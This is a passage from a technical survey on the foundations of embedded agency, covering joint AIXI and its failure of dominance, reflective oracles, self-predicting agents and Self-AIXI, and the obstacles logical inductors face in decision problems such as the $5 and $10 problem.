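2. Each added bit rules out more than 2⁻ⁿ of the probability, so the process must stop adding bits. The result is a finite string z that continues with 0 or 1 with a combined probability of at most 2 × 2⁻ⁿ.
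3. The string z itself is much more probable. A short program that contains n can carry out this process and print z, so the probability of z is at least about 1/n², up to a constant factor. For n = 20, this is 1/400, compared with at most about 1/524,000 for all continuations of z.
4. After z, the prior therefore gives most of its weight to programs that print nothing more. One of them is the program in step 3, which goes on searching forever for another bit to add.
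5. Join such strings together, with n increasing fast enough each time, to form an infinite sequence of actions.

In the copying environment, each percept is a copy of the action before it. Any program that prints the actions and then stops has a slightly longer counterpart that prints each action with its copy, but stops just before the last copy. These counterparts hold at least a fixed share of the weight at infinitely many of the steps where the agent predicts a copy. The probability of the correct percept therefore does not converge to 1.

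AIXI's standard prior does not have this problem, because its hypotheses take actions as inputs and do not predict them. Under the joint prior, the adversary's actions shift weight toward programs that predicted those actions and are about to stop.

The prior keeps giving too much probability to there being no percept at all, which is a milder failure than favoring the wrong percept. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability of the correct bit always stays above some positive constant, and their proofs imply that the probability of the wrong bit becomes negligible in comparison.

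### The failure of dominance

One prior dominates another if it assigns every sequence at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that the other assigns. The standard bounds on prediction errors depend on dominance. For environments, the comparison uses the probability of a percept sequence given the actions, which is the product of the forecasts at each step.

In the copying environment, joint AIXI's forecast for the correct percept infinitely often falls below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, the product of these forecasts after k such steps is at most 0.9ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. AIXI's prior gives the copying environment a fixed positive weight, so the product of AIXI's forecasts never falls below that weight. Joint AIXI's forecasts therefore do not dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's forecasts do not dominate joint AIXI's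 either, because treating one's own actions as evidence should sometimes improve predictions.

They also describe a compromise in which each hypothesis still uses the actions to forecast the next percept, but only percepts change the hypotheses' weights. The resulting mixture dominates both AIXI's forecasts and joint AIXI's, so it learns the copying environment whatever the agent does. However, it no longer treats actions as evidence about which hypothesis is true, and doing so is much of the reason for using a joint prior.

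### Adversarial actions and the agent's own actions

These theorems do not show that joint AIXI fails when it chooses its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter point out that it may never produce an adversarial sequence, and they do not know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

The copying environment illustrates the difference between the two claims. An agent that always takes action 1 gets the highest reward at every step, and its history is an endless string of 1s. A very short program prints that history, so the prior's predictions quickly become accurate. The ordinary guarantee ensures that the forecasts converge whenever the whole history is computable. Joint AIXI could fail here only by acting in an uncomputable way, even though the best behavior is trivial.

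However, a halting oracle is enough to construct the adversarial sequence, so an agent with one could produce it. We therefore can't rule out the failure by arguing that the adversary is more powerful than the agent. There is no known reason why maximizing reward would lead the agent to produce the sequence, but there is also no proof that it never would.

The same analysis of percepts applies to an agent that predicts its later actions instead of planning them. Such an agent must also forecast its own behavior accurately, and the theorems establish little about the accuracy of those forecasts.

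### Normalizing the prior

The adversary relies on the probability that the sequence ends, so an obvious response is to remove that probability. Solomonoff normalization does this by dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of these probabilities. If the prior gives 0.3 to a 0, 0.1 to a 1, and 0.6 to the end of the sequence, the normalized probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Most researchers use the unnormalized prior because it is technically more convenient and the difference rarely matters.

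Suppose a computable rule predicts only some bits of a sequence and is never wrong. Lattimore and colleagues prove that if the rule makes infinitely many predictions, the normalized probability of the bit it predicts converges to 1, however irregular the rest of the sequence is.

The proof compares the programs that continue a history with the right bit to those that continue it with the wrong one. Because the rule is computable, we can detect when a program's output first breaks it and cut off the output there. Each program that prints the wrong bit then amounts to a program with one finite output. Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky had proved, but not yet published, that such programs' share of the prior's probability tends to zero along any infinite sequence. The wrong bit's probability therefore becomes negligible compared with the right bit's. Since normalization leaves only these two possibilities,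 the right bit's probability converges to 1.

Wyeth and Hutter apply this result to agents. In a deterministic environment of the kind the prior covers, the next percept is a computable function of the history and the latest action. With the normalized prior, the forecast for the actual percept therefore converges to 1 for every infinite sequence of actions, including adversarial ones. The agent does not need a stronger oracle, because the normalized forecasts are also ratios of probabilities that it can approximate from below.

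The result does not cover environments with random percepts, such as a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes a random error 1% of the time. Lattimore and colleagues left that case open, and Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to it. There is also no bound on how long learning takes, whereas the ordinary guarantee for a computable source limits the total number of errors.

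Accurate forecasts do not guarantee good choices. AIXI's prior dominates every environment in its class, but Leike (2016) shows in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an unlucky choice of universal prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

### Why a stronger oracle does not close the gap

If the problem is that the hypotheses lack the agent's oracle, we could give it to them. The prior would then cover programs with a halting oracle, including the agent described above. But a program that approximates this larger prior from below calls the halting oracle, so the agent would need a stronger oracle to calculate its forecasts.

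| Hypotheses may use | The agent needs, to calculate its forecasts |
|---|---|
| No oracle | O₁, a halting oracle for ordinary programs |
| O₁ | O₂, a halting oracle for programs that use O₁ |
| O₂ | O₃, a halting oracle for programs that use O₂ |

Kusum states the general result for any deterministic oracle A, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same question. If a predictor dominates every hypothesis that programs with A can approximate from below, its forecasts are limit computable for programs with A, but no program with A can compute them. Programs with the next oracle in the hierarchy can compute those forecasts. But if the hypotheses may also use that oracle, the set of hypotheses grows, and no program with that oracle can compute the forecasts for the larger set.

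No program with access to A can compute the forecasts, for the same reason that no computable prior covers every computable process. If one could, another program with access to A could run it and, at every step, print a bit with a forecast probability below 0.6, so the predictor would not dominate that second program.

Leike and Hutter give a similar argument about AIXI's actions. If AIXI's policy were computable, its hypotheses would include an environment that runs this policy and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows it, but a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. Let w be the prior weight of this environment, and scale values so that the maximum is 1. In this environment, AIXI learns that following its policy earns no reward, so the value it expects from doing so eventually falls below w. The expected value of deviating is always at least w, because AIXI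 never sees evidence against the environment. An optimal agent would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the policy is optimal. The same reasoning applies if the agent and its hypotheses share any deterministic oracle.

This argument rules out only exact optimality, because an agent allowed to fall short of the optimum by more than w could keep following the policy. But Leike and Hutter also construct universal priors under which an agent must solve the halting problem even to choose within a fixed margin of the best.

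All of these contradictions require a program that works out what the oracle's answers imply about a prediction or an action and then does the opposite. Reflective oracles avoid them by randomizing their answers when any fixed answer would be wrong.

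## Reflective oracles and an agent that can predict itself

A halting oracle answers questions only about programs that cannot call it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced an oracle that also answers questions about programs that can call it. These programs may flip coins, and the questions are about their output probabilities. The oracle may flip coins too, but only when its definition leaves the answer open. An agent with such an oracle can have a prior that includes the agent's own program.

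### What the oracle answers

A query has three parts: a program T, a history x that T reads as input, and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose first that T always halts and prints 0 or 1. The oracle's answer is then

- 1 if T prints 1 with probability greater than p,
- 0 if T prints 1 with probability less than p,
- 0 or 1, possibly at random, if the probability is exactly p.

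Each call to the oracle uses fresh randomness, so the same query at the boundary can get different answers. T may call the same oracle, in which case T's output probabilities also depend on the oracle's randomness.

A program that sometimes runs forever leaves part of the probability unassigned. Suppose T prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise prints nothing. The oracle must then have a cutoff q somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, and answer 1 for every threshold below q and 0 for every threshold above it. In general, the cutoff has to satisfy

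P(T prints 1 | x) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(T prints 0 | x)

If T always halts, the two ends are equal and q is the probability that T prints 1.

Because q can be anywhere in this range, a reflective oracle doesn't necessarily let us determine whether a program halts. Suppose one program runs a second program and prints 1 if the second program halts. If the second program halts, q is 1. If it runs forever, q can be any number from 0 to 1, including 1, so a query with a cutoff of 1 may not distinguish the two cases.

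*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition to programs with more than two possible outputs. Each output has its own cutoff, and the cutoffs must add up to 1. The paper's oracle can also treat actions and percepts as separate types of output, so the probabilities of the possible actions add up to 1, as do those of the possible percepts.

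### The program that does the opposite

Let L be a program that queries the oracle about L itself, with a threshold of 1/2. It prints 0 if the answer is 1, and 1 if the answer is 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, L prints 1 with probability 1 − r. There are three cases:

- If 1 − r is greater than 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1. Then r = 1 and L never prints 1, which is a contradiction.
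- If 1 − r is less than 1/2, the oracle must always answer 0. Then r = 0 and L always prints 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − r is exactly 1/2, the oracle may randomize. It answers 1 half the time, and L prints 1 half the time.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with probability 1/2. That probability depends on the threshold. If L used a threshold of 0.3, it would have to print 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle would answer 1 with probability 0.7.

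### Why such an oracle exists

A reflective oracle has to give consistent answers about all programs at once, including programs that query it about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. The proof starts from a candidate consisting of two infinite tables. The first gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query. The second gives, for each program at each stage of its computation, a proposed probability that it will print 1.

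The claims in a candidate may be wrong, so the proof defines how to revise them:

1. For each query, compare the claimed output probability with the threshold. If it is higher, the new probability of answering 1 is 1. If it is lower, the new probability is 0. If they are equal, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed.
2. For each program, look one step ahead. If the program has halted, the new claim is 1 or 0, depending on what it printed. If the next step is an ordinary one, copy the claim for the state it leads to. If the next step is a coin flip or an oracle call, average the claims for the two possible states, using the first table for the oracle's probabilities.

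A fixed point is a candidate that is one of its own allowed revisions. Applying the second rule n times at a fixed point shows that each claim lies between the probability that the program prints 1 within n steps and 1 minus the probability that it prints 0 within n steps. As n grows, these bounds approach the two ends of the range for q, so the first table describes a reflective oracle.

Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists. It requires that averaging two allowed revisions gives another allowed revision, and that the revision rule has no gaps. The rule meets both requirements because the oracle can answer with any probability at the boundary. For L, let s be the claimed probability that it prints 1. The code of L requires s = 1 − r. The first rule requires r = 0 when s is below 1/2 and r = 1 when s is above it. If r had to jump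 from 0 to 1, no pair of values would satisfy both conditions. Allowing every value of r at s = 1/2 fills the gap, and s = r = 1/2 satisfies both.

The theorem gives no method for finding the oracle. For some finite sets of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary construction. Suppose the set contains n queries, all about programs that call the oracle at most B times each and only on queries in the set. One can then write down a game with n(2B + 1) players in which every Nash equilibrium gives a correct set of answers. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. For L, the game has three players.

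Many reflective oracles exist, because an oracle can assign any cutoff to a program that never halts. Wyeth and colleagues note that every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, although no single oracle makes all of them computable. Some reflective oracles are limit computable.

### Turning unreliable programs into probability distributions

The cutoffs turn any program into a source of forecasts for the next bit. If x is the sequence so far, the cutoff q is the forecast probability that the next bit is 1, and 1 − q is the probability that it is 0. Multiplying these forecasts gives every finite sequence a probability, and the probabilities of a sequence's two one-bit extensions always add up to the probability of the sequence itself. This distribution is called the completion of the program. In the earlier example, where the probabilities of 1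 and 0 were 0.3 and 0.5, Solomonoff normalization would change them to 0.375 and 0.625, whereas the oracle's cutoff can be any q between 0.3 and 0.5.

Solomonoff had to include hypotheses whose probabilities can sum to less than one. With a reflective oracle, this is unnecessary because every program has a completion, so a list of all programs is also a list of proper probability distributions.

A program can find q to any accuracy by binary search over the threshold. If a threshold equals q, the oracle's answer may be random, but q lies on the edge of both halves, so the search succeeds either way. The search never runs T, so it finishes even if T would not.

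A program can also print 1 with probability exactly q using only estimates of q. It generates a random number between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, and refines its estimate of q until it can tell which number is larger. It prints 1 if the random number is smaller and 0 otherwise. This program halts with probability 1. In general, if a program with the oracle can compute a distribution's forecasts to any desired accuracy, the distribution is the completion of some program.

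### A mixture that belongs to its own class

A mixture over the completed distributions gives each distribution ν a positive weight w(ν), with larger weights for shorter programs. Its probability for a sequence x is the sum of w(ν)ν(x) over all ν. If the weights are computable and add up to 1, a program with the oracle can compute the mixture's forecasts, so the mixture is one of its own hypotheses. With a deterministic oracle, the corresponding mixture always needs a stronger oracle than its hypotheses do.

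The usual simplicity weights take more work, because we can only approximate them from below and they add up to less than 1. A forecast would again be a ratio of two rising estimates, which can rise or fall. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a program Q that has access to its own code. Write Q(x) for the probability that Q's completion gives to x. After reading x, the program does the following:

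1. It finds Q(x) by binary search with the oracle. This does not require running Q, so there is no infinite regress.
2. For each possible next symbol s, it approximates the sum of w(ν)ν(xs) from below and divides by Q(x). Only the numerator is now known just from below, so the program can also approximate the ratio from below.
3. It prints s with the resulting probability. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, it sometimes prints nothing, and the oracle distributes the remainder among the symbols.

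Completion can only increase the probability of each symbol. Therefore

Q(xs) = Q(x) × Q(s | x) ≥ Q(x) × [sum of w(ν)ν(xs)] / Q(x) = sum of w(ν)ν(xs)

The completion of Q gives every sequence at least as much probability as the weighted sum does, so it dominates every hypothesis in the class. It also belongs to the class, because it is the completion of a program. This distribution, written ξ, is the reflective-oracle counterpart of the universal prior.

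The adversary that defeats every computable predictor is now one of the hypotheses. At each step, it queries whether ξ's forecast for a 1 is above 1/2 and prints the less likely bit. Whenever the forecast is not exactly 1/2, the program's output is certain and the forecast is off by more than 1/2. Because ξ dominates this program, with probability 1 such errors happen only finitely many times. After the last error, the forecast is always exactly 1/2, and the oracle's random answers make the program's output random.

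Kusum shows that any distribution one can compute from ξ's forecasts is also in the class. Conversely, one can compute every distribution in the class from a slightly altered version of ξ, whose forecasts at certain histories encode the forecasts of every hypothesis. The alteration changes at most one forecast along any infinite sequence, and the altered version still dominates the class.

### Comparing two actions with one query

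Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate decision-making with a world program that pays $20 if the agent takes action 0 and $15 if it takes action 1. Suppose that $20 has a utility of 1 and $15 a utility of 0.75. Let C be a program that prints 1 with probability

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

The agent queries the oracle about C with a threshold of 1/2 and uses the answer as its action. Since 0.375 is less than 1/2, the answer is 0, and the agent gets $20.

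The probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. If the actions are equally good, the probability is 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then acceptable. The agent can therefore choose optimally without finding out whether there is a tie, which an agent with a halting oracle could not do. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the better one with the third, and so on.

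The agent calls an oracle instead of estimating the utilities by simulating the world many times, because the world may contain other agents of the same kind. Those agents would simulate the first agent in turn, and the simulations would never end. An agent that only makes an oracle call always halts, so other programs can safely run it.

In the original construction, C replaces the agent's output with 0 or 1 and leaves the rest of the world program unchanged, so the agent follows CDT. The query also works for EDT if the utilities are conditional expectations that a program with the oracle can compute.

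### Wyeth's self-predicting agent

Wyeth uses ξ as the prior over the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and applies the one-step evidential rule to it. A program with the reflective oracle can follow this rule exactly. It computes each action's value to any desired accuracy as the agent with a halting oracle does, but with ξ's forecasts. It then converts the difference between two values into the output probability of a comparison program like C, and queries the oracle with a threshold of 1/2. The comparison program can have exactly the right output probability even though it only estimates the values.

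The agent does not need the margin of error ε that it would need with a halting oracle. More importantly, its policy is now the output distribution of a program that uses the same oracle as the agent's hypotheses. If the environment is also such a program, as every computable environment is, then a single program can generate the whole history by running the agent's program for the actions and the environment's program for the percepts.

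This combined program is one of ξ's hypotheses, so the agent's prior has a grain of truth. If the program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, for example, ξ assigns the actual history at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times its probability under the true process. As a result, the agent's forecasts of percepts and of its own actions converge to the correct probabilities along the history that actually occurs. Joint AIXI's prior had no such guarantee with a halting oracle, because its hypotheses could not use the agent's oracle.

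The agent consults ξ and ξ predicts the agent, but the definition of ξ does not mention the agent. We first fix an oracle with consistent answers about every program, including the agent's, then use it to define ξ, and finally use ξ to define the agent. The fixed-point theorem resolves the circularity by proving that such an oracle exists.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate agents all use the same reflective oracle. The assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, because the agent needs only one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment. The environment does not have to use the oracle.

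Wyeth also asks what happens if the agent reads its own source code. It would presumably become nearly certain of what it will do. This cannot cause a division by zero, because one of ξ's hypotheses is a fair random source, which can produce any finite history. It is less clear what the agent would believe about actions it considers extremely unlikely.

### Separate models of the agent and the environment

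An earlier agent, Self-AIXI, has separate beliefs about itself and its environment. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues designed it in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) as an idealized version of systems such as MuZero, which search for good actions and then train a model to predict what the search will choose. The trained model makes later searches more efficient. Self-AIXI goes further and replaces almost all planning with predictions of its own behavior.

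Self-AIXI uses a mixture over policies, ζ, to predict its own next action and a mixture over environments, ψ, to predict the next percept. Each action changes the weights of the policies, and each percept changes the weights of the environments. Self-AIXI evaluates each possible action by calculating the expected discounted reward if percepts follow ψ and its later actions follow ζ. It then takes the action with the highest value.

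In a small set of experiments, Catt and colleagues compared a practical approximation of Self-AIXI with an approximation of AIXI that plans by search. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in the other two. Their theory requires ζ to include Self-AIXI's own policy, but they left the choice of a suitable policy class to future work. Wyeth and colleagues supply such a class. If ζ covers all policies, and ψ all environments, that programs can compute with a reflective oracle, then ζ includes Self-AIXI's policy.

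Wyeth and colleagues also correct an equation in the original Self-AIXI paper. The equation calculates an action's value without first updating the policy weights on that action. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to a policy that always saves money and one that always spends it. If the agent updates on saving today, it expects to keep saving, but without that update it still expects to spend tomorrow with probability 1/2. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the equation as written would make Self-AIXI a one-step causal decision theorist, which is inconsistent with the rest of the paper.

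Self-AIXI's two mixtures seem to express a different view of the world from Wyeth's single mixture. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle the difference is surprisingly small. Let ψζ be the joint distribution that uses ζ for each action and ψ for each percept. The proof compares it with ξ in both directions:

1. A program with the oracle can follow ζ and ψ in turn, so ψζ is one of ξ's hypotheses. If its weight is c, then ξ(h) ≥ c × ψζ(h) for every history h.
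2. A program with the oracle can also compute ξ's forecasts of percepts, so these forecasts define one of the environments in ψ. If its weight is u, ψ gives the percepts in h at least u times the product of ξ's percept forecasts.
3. In the same way, ξ's forecasts of actions define one of the policies in ζ. If its weight is v, ζ gives the actions in h at least v times the product of ξ's action forecasts.
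4. The product of ξ's forecasts for all the actions and percepts is ξ(h). Multiplying the inequalities from steps 2 and 3 therefore gives ψζ(h) ≥ uv × ξ(h).

Together, these inequalities bound ξ(h) between c × ψζ(h) and ψζ(h)/(uv) for every history h. If c is 1/1,000 and uv is 1/1,000,000, then ξ(h) is at most a million times ψζ(h), and ψζ(h) is at most a thousand times ξ(h), however long the history is.

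Actions never directly change the weights of environments in ψ, but one of those environments makes the same forecasts as ξ, which use the agent's past actions as evidence about what will happen. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is part of its world, and Wyeth's agent can learn that it is separate from its environment. The argument fails for the ordinary universal prior, because its forecasts are only limit computable and so do not define one of AIXI's environments.

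The two agents may still act differently, because a bound on the probabilities of whole histories allows large differences in individual forecasts, especially after actions the agent has rarely taken. Wyeth describes the choice between the priors as essentially one of inductive bias, meaning the assumptions a learner makes before it sees any data.

### When something interferes with the agent's actions

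Because Wyeth's agent predicts its later actions, it can learn that it does not fully control them. Suppose that for the nuclear cleanup robot from the earlier example, cleaning a radioactive room is worth 1, working elsewhere is worth 0.4, and radiation makes the robot fail with probability 0.8 once it is inside. A planner that assumes it will carry out its plan values the room at 1 and goes in, while an agent that has learned how it behaves there values the room at 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and works elsewhere.

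Wyeth represents the interference by a function that takes the history and the action the agent selects, and returns the action that occurs. If a program with the oracle can compute this function, the combination of agent, interference and environment is still one of ξ's hypotheses, so the agent's forecasts converge as before, even if no one tells it that interference is possible.

The best choice depends on the kind of interference. If the agent has no control, the action that occurs does not depend on its selection, so every selection is equally good. If the agent has noisy control, another action sometimes replaces its selection, but the selected action is still the most likely to occur, so selecting the best action is still optimal. If every action always has at least some fixed chance of occurring, the interference also makes the agent try every action, and its estimates converge to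 the true values of all its actions, given how it will behave later.

The agent responds badly when something always swaps actions 1 and 2. If it wants action 1 to occur, it selects action 1, and action 2 occurs. This happens because the rule evaluates the actions that occur without considering which selections would cause them. Wyeth and Hutter had earlier designed a variant of AIXI that handles such swaps by recalculating its true action history at every step. Wyeth still considers the simpler agent's response fairly reasonable, arguing that a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants to take if it has control.

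### Learning when part of the world is unpredictable

The grain of truth requires that a program with the oracle generate the whole history. Kusum proves that ξ can also learn regularities in sequences that do not meet this condition. For example, ξ always learns the rule of the copying environment, which the ordinary universal prior can fail to learn.

The theorem covers incomplete models, which restrict the next bit's probability without fully determining it. After each history, such a model gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a 1. For the copying rule, both bounds equal the previous bit when a copy is due, and they are 0 and 1 otherwise. Suppose the bounds are computable, and let d be the distance from ξ's forecast to the allowed range, or 0 if the forecast is inside it. For any process that respects the bounds, computable or not,

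2 × (expected sum of d² over all steps) ≤ (K + C) × ln 2

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the bounds, and C is a constant that does not depend on them. The sum is finite, so d converges to 0 with probability 1. For example, if K + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500.

The proof compares ξ with a corrected version of itself, which replaces any forecast outside the allowed range with the nearest value inside it. If the range is 0.6 to 0.8 and ξ forecasts 0.4, the corrected forecast is 0.6. A program with the oracle can compute these corrections, so the corrected version is one of ξ's hypotheses, and ξ's total logarithmic score can be worse than the corrected version's by at most a fixed amount. But whichever permitted process generates the data, each forecast that misses the range by d makes ξ's expected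 score at least 2d² worse than the corrected version's. The expected sum of the squared misses is therefore finite. This proof does not work for the ordinary universal prior, because its corrected version would not generally be among its hypotheses.

When the two bounds are equal, the model specifies an exact probability, which can be any value from 0 to 1. Kusum's theorem therefore covers random rules, a case that remains open for the normalized universal prior.

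The rule that generates an agent's percepts is an incomplete model that does not restrict actions. Therefore, if the environment is computable, ξ's forecasts of the next percept become accurate along the actual history, however the agent or an adversary chooses the actions. This holds even for the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor errs at random 1% of the time, if the percept's probabilities are a computable function of the history and the latest action.

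A further theorem covers events over any fixed number of future steps, with a bound that grows with that number. But to calculate the value of an action, the agent also needs to predict its own later behavior, and an incomplete model that doesn't predict actions cannot provide those predictions.

Kusum also proves a form of calibration for every infinite sequence. Suppose we weight the steps where ξ's forecast for a 1 lies between 0.7 and 0.8, giving less weight to forecasts near the ends of this range. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted fraction of 1s among those steps eventually comes arbitrarily close to the range.

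## Learned beliefs about one's own output: logical inductors

An agent on an ordinary computer has no oracle, but it can have its own source code. The code determines the agent's output, though the agent cannot know that output until it finishes the computation. The fourth approach treats the output as an unknown mathematical fact, which the agent learns to predict from experience with similar facts.

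*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why we might not know what a computer will print. We may not know its input, which could depend on a coin toss we did not see. Or we may know the program and the input but not have finished the calculation, for example if the program prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. A standard Bayesian reasoner cannot be uncertain in the second way. If the digit is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and the laws of probability require the reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of the axioms.

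Soares and Fallenstein had already noted that an agent with uncertain beliefs would have to evaluate each policy conditional on the logical fact that its own program outputs that policy, but they had no satisfactory theory of such beliefs. Logical induction was the first serious candidate for a theory that decision theorists could try.

### Prices, traders and the criterion

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day, where a day is one stage of a computation. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents means a probability of 0.75. The theory has three components:

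1. The deductive process is a program that publishes a growing list of proven statements. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
2. The market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day.
3. A trader is a program that issues an order each day. The order specifies how many shares of each statement to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far.

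A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to write its order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The order must also depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the number of shares. Without continuity, there may be no price that balances the market. For example, if a statement is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents and sell one share at 50 cents or above, and so trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones makes no trade at some price in between.

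We measure a trader's success by valuing its shares in every world still logically consistent with the statements published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader never has more than $50 at risk, and then gains 50 cents a day forever.

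A trader can also profit from statements that no one proves. Suppose arithmetic proves "X or Y" but neither X nor Y. A trader who buys ten shares of X at 20 cents and ten of Y at 30 cents pays $5. Once the deductive process publishes "X or Y", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable logical inductors exist. For any continuous trader, a program can find prices at which the trader makes essentially no profit. The program combines the efficiently computable traders into one large trader, which takes more of them into account each day. It then sets prices at which this combined trader makes essentially no profit.

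Many good habits of reasoning follow from this criterion, because a trader could profit from any easily described pattern that the prices kept failing to reflect. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. If a quick program generates a series of theorems, their prices approach $1, often long before the proofs appear. The market also learns accurate beliefs about its own current prices. But these results concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long it takes. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and it does not make decisions.

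### Conditioning on "my program outputs a"

To turn a logical inductor into an agent, let Aₙ be the output of the agent's program on day n and Uₙ the resulting utility. The evidential rule becomes:

on day n, output the action a that maximizes Eₙ[ Uₙ | Aₙ = a ]

Here Eₙ is the expected value according to the prices on day n. If the utility is always 0 or 1, the conditional expectation is the price of "Aₙ = a and Uₙ = 1" divided by the price of "Aₙ = a". If these prices are 6 cents and 10 cents, the conditional expectation is 0.6.

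The agent's program reads the prices, and some of those prices concern the program itself. This does not create an endless loop, because the market computes its prices for day n without running Aₙ, and Aₙ then uses them. The market may predict the action wrongly. Later the deductive process publishes what the agent did, and traders that predicted it better gain influence over future prices.

Traders can also bet on conditional probabilities. To bet on X given A at a price of q, a trader buys one share of "A and X" and sells q shares of "A". If A is true, the trader gains 1 − q when X is true and loses q when it is false. If A is false, all the shares are worthless and the bet is void. A bet about what an action leads to therefore changes the trader's wealth only if the agent takes that action.

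### Beliefs about the untaken action

These void bets are the source of the first problem in Garrabrant (2017), *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. Each day, an agent that follows the rule faces the $5 and $10 problem. One would expect it to learn to take the $10, but Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor with which it never does:

1. Build the market in the usual way, but give one trader most of the wealth at the start.
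2. This trader spends everything on conditional bets, which set the expected utility of taking the $5 at 5 and that of taking the $10 at 0. No other trader is rich enough to change these values much.
3. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
4. The bets about the $5 were accurate and the bets about the $10 are void. The trader has lost nothing, so it does the same the next day.

The construction assumes that the deductive process publishes each day's outcome before the next choice. If publication takes longer, the trader can do the same on a sequence of days spaced far enough apart.

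The market satisfies the criterion throughout. A trader that correctly values the $10 bill at $10 cannot profit, because its bets are void too. The false belief is the learned counterpart of a spurious counterfactual in proof search. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent in this position does not escape by learning or thinking more about the problem.

Proofs would solve this example. A commenter on the post observed that if the market's prices obey propositional logic and every statement already proven has a price of $1, the agent takes the $10, since one can prove from the world's code that doing so yields $10. But the example stands in for harder decisions, where the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and so has to generalize from experience.

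Another commenter asked whether the rich trader was a fair test, and suggested adding traders who bet that every action has at least a small probability. The reply was that such bets cost the rich trader nothing, because it loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, not if the market merely expects that it might. The respondent also conceded that the example is a worst case, chosen because it is hard to work out how a typical logical inductor behaves.

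### Forced exploration

The obvious repair is to make the agent sometimes take the $10. Each day, it takes each action with a small probability ε regardless of the expected values, using a pseudorandom sequence that the market can't predict. Bets about the $10 are then sometimes valid, and the rich trader loses money on them. Garrabrant reports that this agent converges to taking the $10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

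First, exploring can be disastrous, because an agent that makes thousands of decisions will sooner or later try even its worst options. Second, and more subtly, an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately, because other agents can predict only the deliberate one.

Garrabrant illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has the same beliefs as the agent. Suppose the agent receives the value of the bill it takes, plus $100 times the market's probability that it takes the $5. It explores each action 1% of the time. The table gives the payoffs for two habits.

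| Usual choice | Market's probability of the $5 | Payoff on days it takes the $5 | Payoff on days it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $5 | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| The $10 | 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

The market cannot predict when the agent will explore, so its probability is the same on exploration days as on other days. The agent therefore finds that taking the $10 pays $5 more than taking the $5, whatever its habit. It learns to take the $10 and usually gets $11, although a habit of taking the $5 would usually have paid $104. Learning from exploration thus makes an evidential agent choose as CDT would.

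The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power who tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both start by cooperating. The opponent can't foresee the agent's random defections, so each one earns the agent more than cooperating would, and the agent learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect defection and defects too, but the agent treats this as unrelated to its own choice. The distortion disappears if the predictor is powerful enough to foresee the exploration.

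### Ignoring the result of a calculation

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even with such a powerful predictor. It comes from counterfactual mugging, which Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use to explain updatelessness in *Understanding Trust*. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that updates on seeing heads expects only to lose $10 by paying, so it refuses. An updateless agent evaluates policies with the probabilities it had before the toss, so it pays.

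In Garrabrant's version, the agent knows a bit b through its deductive process. The predictor is far more powerful but does not know b, and considers 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent again chooses between the two bills. When b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, if the predictor expects it to take the $5 when b is 0.

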